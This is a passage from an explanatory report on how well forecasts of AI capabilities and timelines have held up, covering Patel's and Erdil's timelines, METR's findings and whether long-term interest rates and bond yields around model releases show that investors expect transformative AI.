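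Recent predictions by AI company leaders have often been too early as well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, of which only the one about the Olympiad gold medal came true. The misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its sample probably contains more misses than a representative one would. Todd found that events company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. These errors are small compared with Simon's, but they are large enough to justify doubting exact dates given by people who sell AI.

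Forecasters who assumed that the economy would behave normally in 2025 were about right, even though AI reached gold-medal standard that year and surprised nearly every superforecaster. Professional forecasters expected US growth of 2.0%, and Economist Writing Every Day's *How Good Were 2025 Forecasts?* found that the actual rate was on track to be slightly higher. Unemployment was 4.6% in November, compared with a forecast of 4.3%. Todd, who expected faster AI progress than most panellists, also predicted no large effect on GDP or jobs by now.

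However, this success is weak evidence about 2050. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Such a rule is right almost every year but fails when a trend breaks. Someone who applied it to British growth in 1750 would have been right for a while, but would have missed the later acceleration.

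The other accusation, that critics refuse to accept full automation as a premise, is only partly right. Some respondents to the survey by Karger and colleagues implicitly assumed weaker robots than the rapid scenario described. But others accepted the scenario and still forecast modest growth, and Charles Jones has built models in which machines eventually do everything.

### Why accuracy about AI need not carry over to GDP

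A correct forecast of what AI can do can still lead to a wrong forecast about the economy, because a new ability raises output only if people use it widely and it relieves a bottleneck. In *Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win an Olympiad gold medal would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson predicted that the medal would be just another benchmark. Patel now calls that answer wise, because no sudden change followed the gold medal.

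Tyler Cowen, the economist who rejected Bavarian's forecast of 20% growth, expected AI to match the best human forecasters in one or two years, while Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 AI had probably caught up, the institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cowen was right about this ability, and his doubts about growth do not depend on AI being weak.

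The tournament also found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the settled short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term catastrophic risks were all close to zero. This result concerns catastrophes, not growth, but it is a reason not to choose between forecasts for 2050 based on who did best on benchmarks.

The capability record is still a reason to move growth forecasts earlier if they assume AI will be unable to do research until the 2050s. People who expect trials, construction and human services to limit growth can accept every result in the table above and change their forecasts very little.

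### Patel, Erdil and the holdouts

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind this autumn.

Mathematics was a major reason. Toby Ord had objected that AI is automating proofs but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, which makes the achievement more striking. He also thinks AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, but an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, and it can find one by persistently combining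 known ideas and testing the results.

That argument is sound but limited. A proof checker can establish with certainty whether a proof is correct, using little time or computing power. But testing a training method can take weeks on thousands of chips, and the result may not hold for a larger model.

Patel also cites more direct evidence from METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its own use of AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* points out that METR used Anthropic's private measure of AI ability and data that nobody else can inspect. The article also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and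 conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Several other people shortened their forecasts at about the same time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Thezvi lists the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano among those who responded to METR's report. Because their revisions were partly based on the same report, they are not fully independent evidence.

Patel still has some of his earlier doubts. For a year and a half he had argued that models are less useful because they can't learn on the job as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. He expects automated AI research to overcome models' inability to learn on the job.

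Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has changed his views less. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, his median date for full automation is 2040, and he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, his opponent in the debate, puts that chance above 50%. Both agreed that even a chance of about 20% is high enough to require serious plans.

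Erdil had set out his case for longer timelines in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, when his median for automating all remote work was about 20 years away and he gave it a 30% chance within ten. He argued as follows:

1. Remote work earns people roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, so AI that did all of it might earn about that much.
2. If the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its recent percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.
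3. Growth that fast usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.
4. Better software alone probably won't prevent a slowdown, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments and data from the real world.

AI companies had still beaten revenue forecasts by mid-2026, despite the slowdown. Revenue would have to double about 7.6 times to grow from $100 billion to $20 trillion. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in early 2034. If the growth rate instead fell by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil thought most plausible, it would take about 34 years. The date depends almost entirely on how much growth slows, which nobody can observe yet.

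Erdil dissents on timing but not on growth. He co-wrote *Explosive growth from AI automation*, and his essay calls an economic singularity quite plausible once AI has automated much of the economy. He thinks broad automation must come before the acceleration.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, also doubts that AI progress is leading to general superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that AI will be superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models very different in kind. In an earlier essay, *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he recalls that the main dangers people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when predicted.

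### The interest-rate test

Investors can lose money by being wrong, while forecasters risk little, so investors' behaviour might reveal what they really expect. Share prices are a poor guide to expected economic growth, because AI companies could become very profitable by doing workers' jobs slightly more cheaply, with little effect on growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking instead at long-term real interest rates, the return that lenders get above inflation.

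*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to cause human extinction. A woman who earns $50,000 and expects to earn $500,000 in ten years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow, because an extra thousand dollars would help her much more now than it would then. If most people are in her position, more of them want to borrow than to lend, and interest rates rise until enough people are willing to save. Fear of extinction also raises rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see.

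A simplified version of the standard formula is

r ≈ ρ + d + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, and g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and d is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings worthless. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, d at zero and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If people were sure of 10% growth, the rate would be 11%.

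Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5% in late 2025, far below 11%. Chow and colleagues concluded from the low rates they saw that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors are badly underestimating it.

But few people are sure of rapid growth, and a moderate chance of it has a surprisingly small effect. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, show that "doom" and "bliss" affect bonds identically, because money is useless both to the dead and to people who already have everything. If investors think there is a probability p of either before a 30-year bond pays out, 1 plus its yearly yield rises by a factor of 1/(1−p)^(1/30). A yield of 3% counts as 1.03, for example, and a 10% chance raises that to about 1.034, a yield of 3.4%. Starting from 3%, the increases are:

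| Chance of doom or bliss within 30 years | Increase in the yearly yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 8.2 points |

Very fast growth comes close to "bliss" in this calculation. After twenty years of 30% annual growth, people would be 190 times richer, and with γ at 1, an extra dollar would be worth 1/190 as much to them.

Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't confidently expect transformation. But investors could still give it a 20% chance, because the normal rate is too uncertain for such a chance to be ruled out. Raising γ from 1 to 2 would lift the rate in the first example from 3% to 5%, a bigger change than a 20% chance of transformation would cause.

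Interest rates also rise when governments borrow more and fall when uncertainty about the future leads people to save more. Thirty-year real yields rose by about one percentage point between early 2023 and late 2025, which could reflect higher expectations for AI or larger deficits and tighter monetary policy. Chow and colleagues find that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates, though earlier studies, many using shorter-term rates, found a weak or negative relationship.

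Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". The form growth takes does affect how much people save. Someone who expects AI to double the human lifespan might save more to pay for the extra decades, and someone who expects to lose their job to AI would also save more, even if the economy were booming.

Interest rates reflect what investors with most of the money believe, and many of them may not have thought about AI in 2050. A small group that expects explosive growth can sell long-term bonds or borrow heavily, but it can't move a market as large as US government debt for long. It might wait many years for the bet to pay off, and could earn more by buying shares in AI companies. Investors who expect extinction would never collect on their bet.

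### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines how yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Studying changes around AI news avoids having to guess the normal rate. If good news about AI made investors expect much faster growth, long-term yields should have risen.

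They fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi checked that neither any three releases nor other economic news explained the pattern. Releases came about five weeks apart on average, so the periods studied overlap heavily. Andrews and Farboodi adjusted for this statistically, but the overlap makes any single release hard to interpret.

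Read through the simple formula with γ at 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for news of faster AI progress to do either. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations:

- AI may shift wealth to people who own shares, leaving those who buy safe bonds expecting to consume less even as the economy grows faster.
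- The gains may go to rich households, which save more of their income and bid up the price of bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The first two would also weaken the original test, because under either one investors could expect rapid growth while yields stay low.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fall after the release of closed models, which only the developer can run, and rise after the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This fits the idea that investors expect closed models to concentrate the gains and open models to spread them, but it doesn't prove it.

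Spending on AI is a more bullish signal. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 study by Wachter and Wachter, who infer from technology companies' investment and industry forecasts that the companies expect high but very uncertain GDP growth. This investment reflects the beliefs of a handful of firms, each of which may also be spending to avoid falling behind the others.
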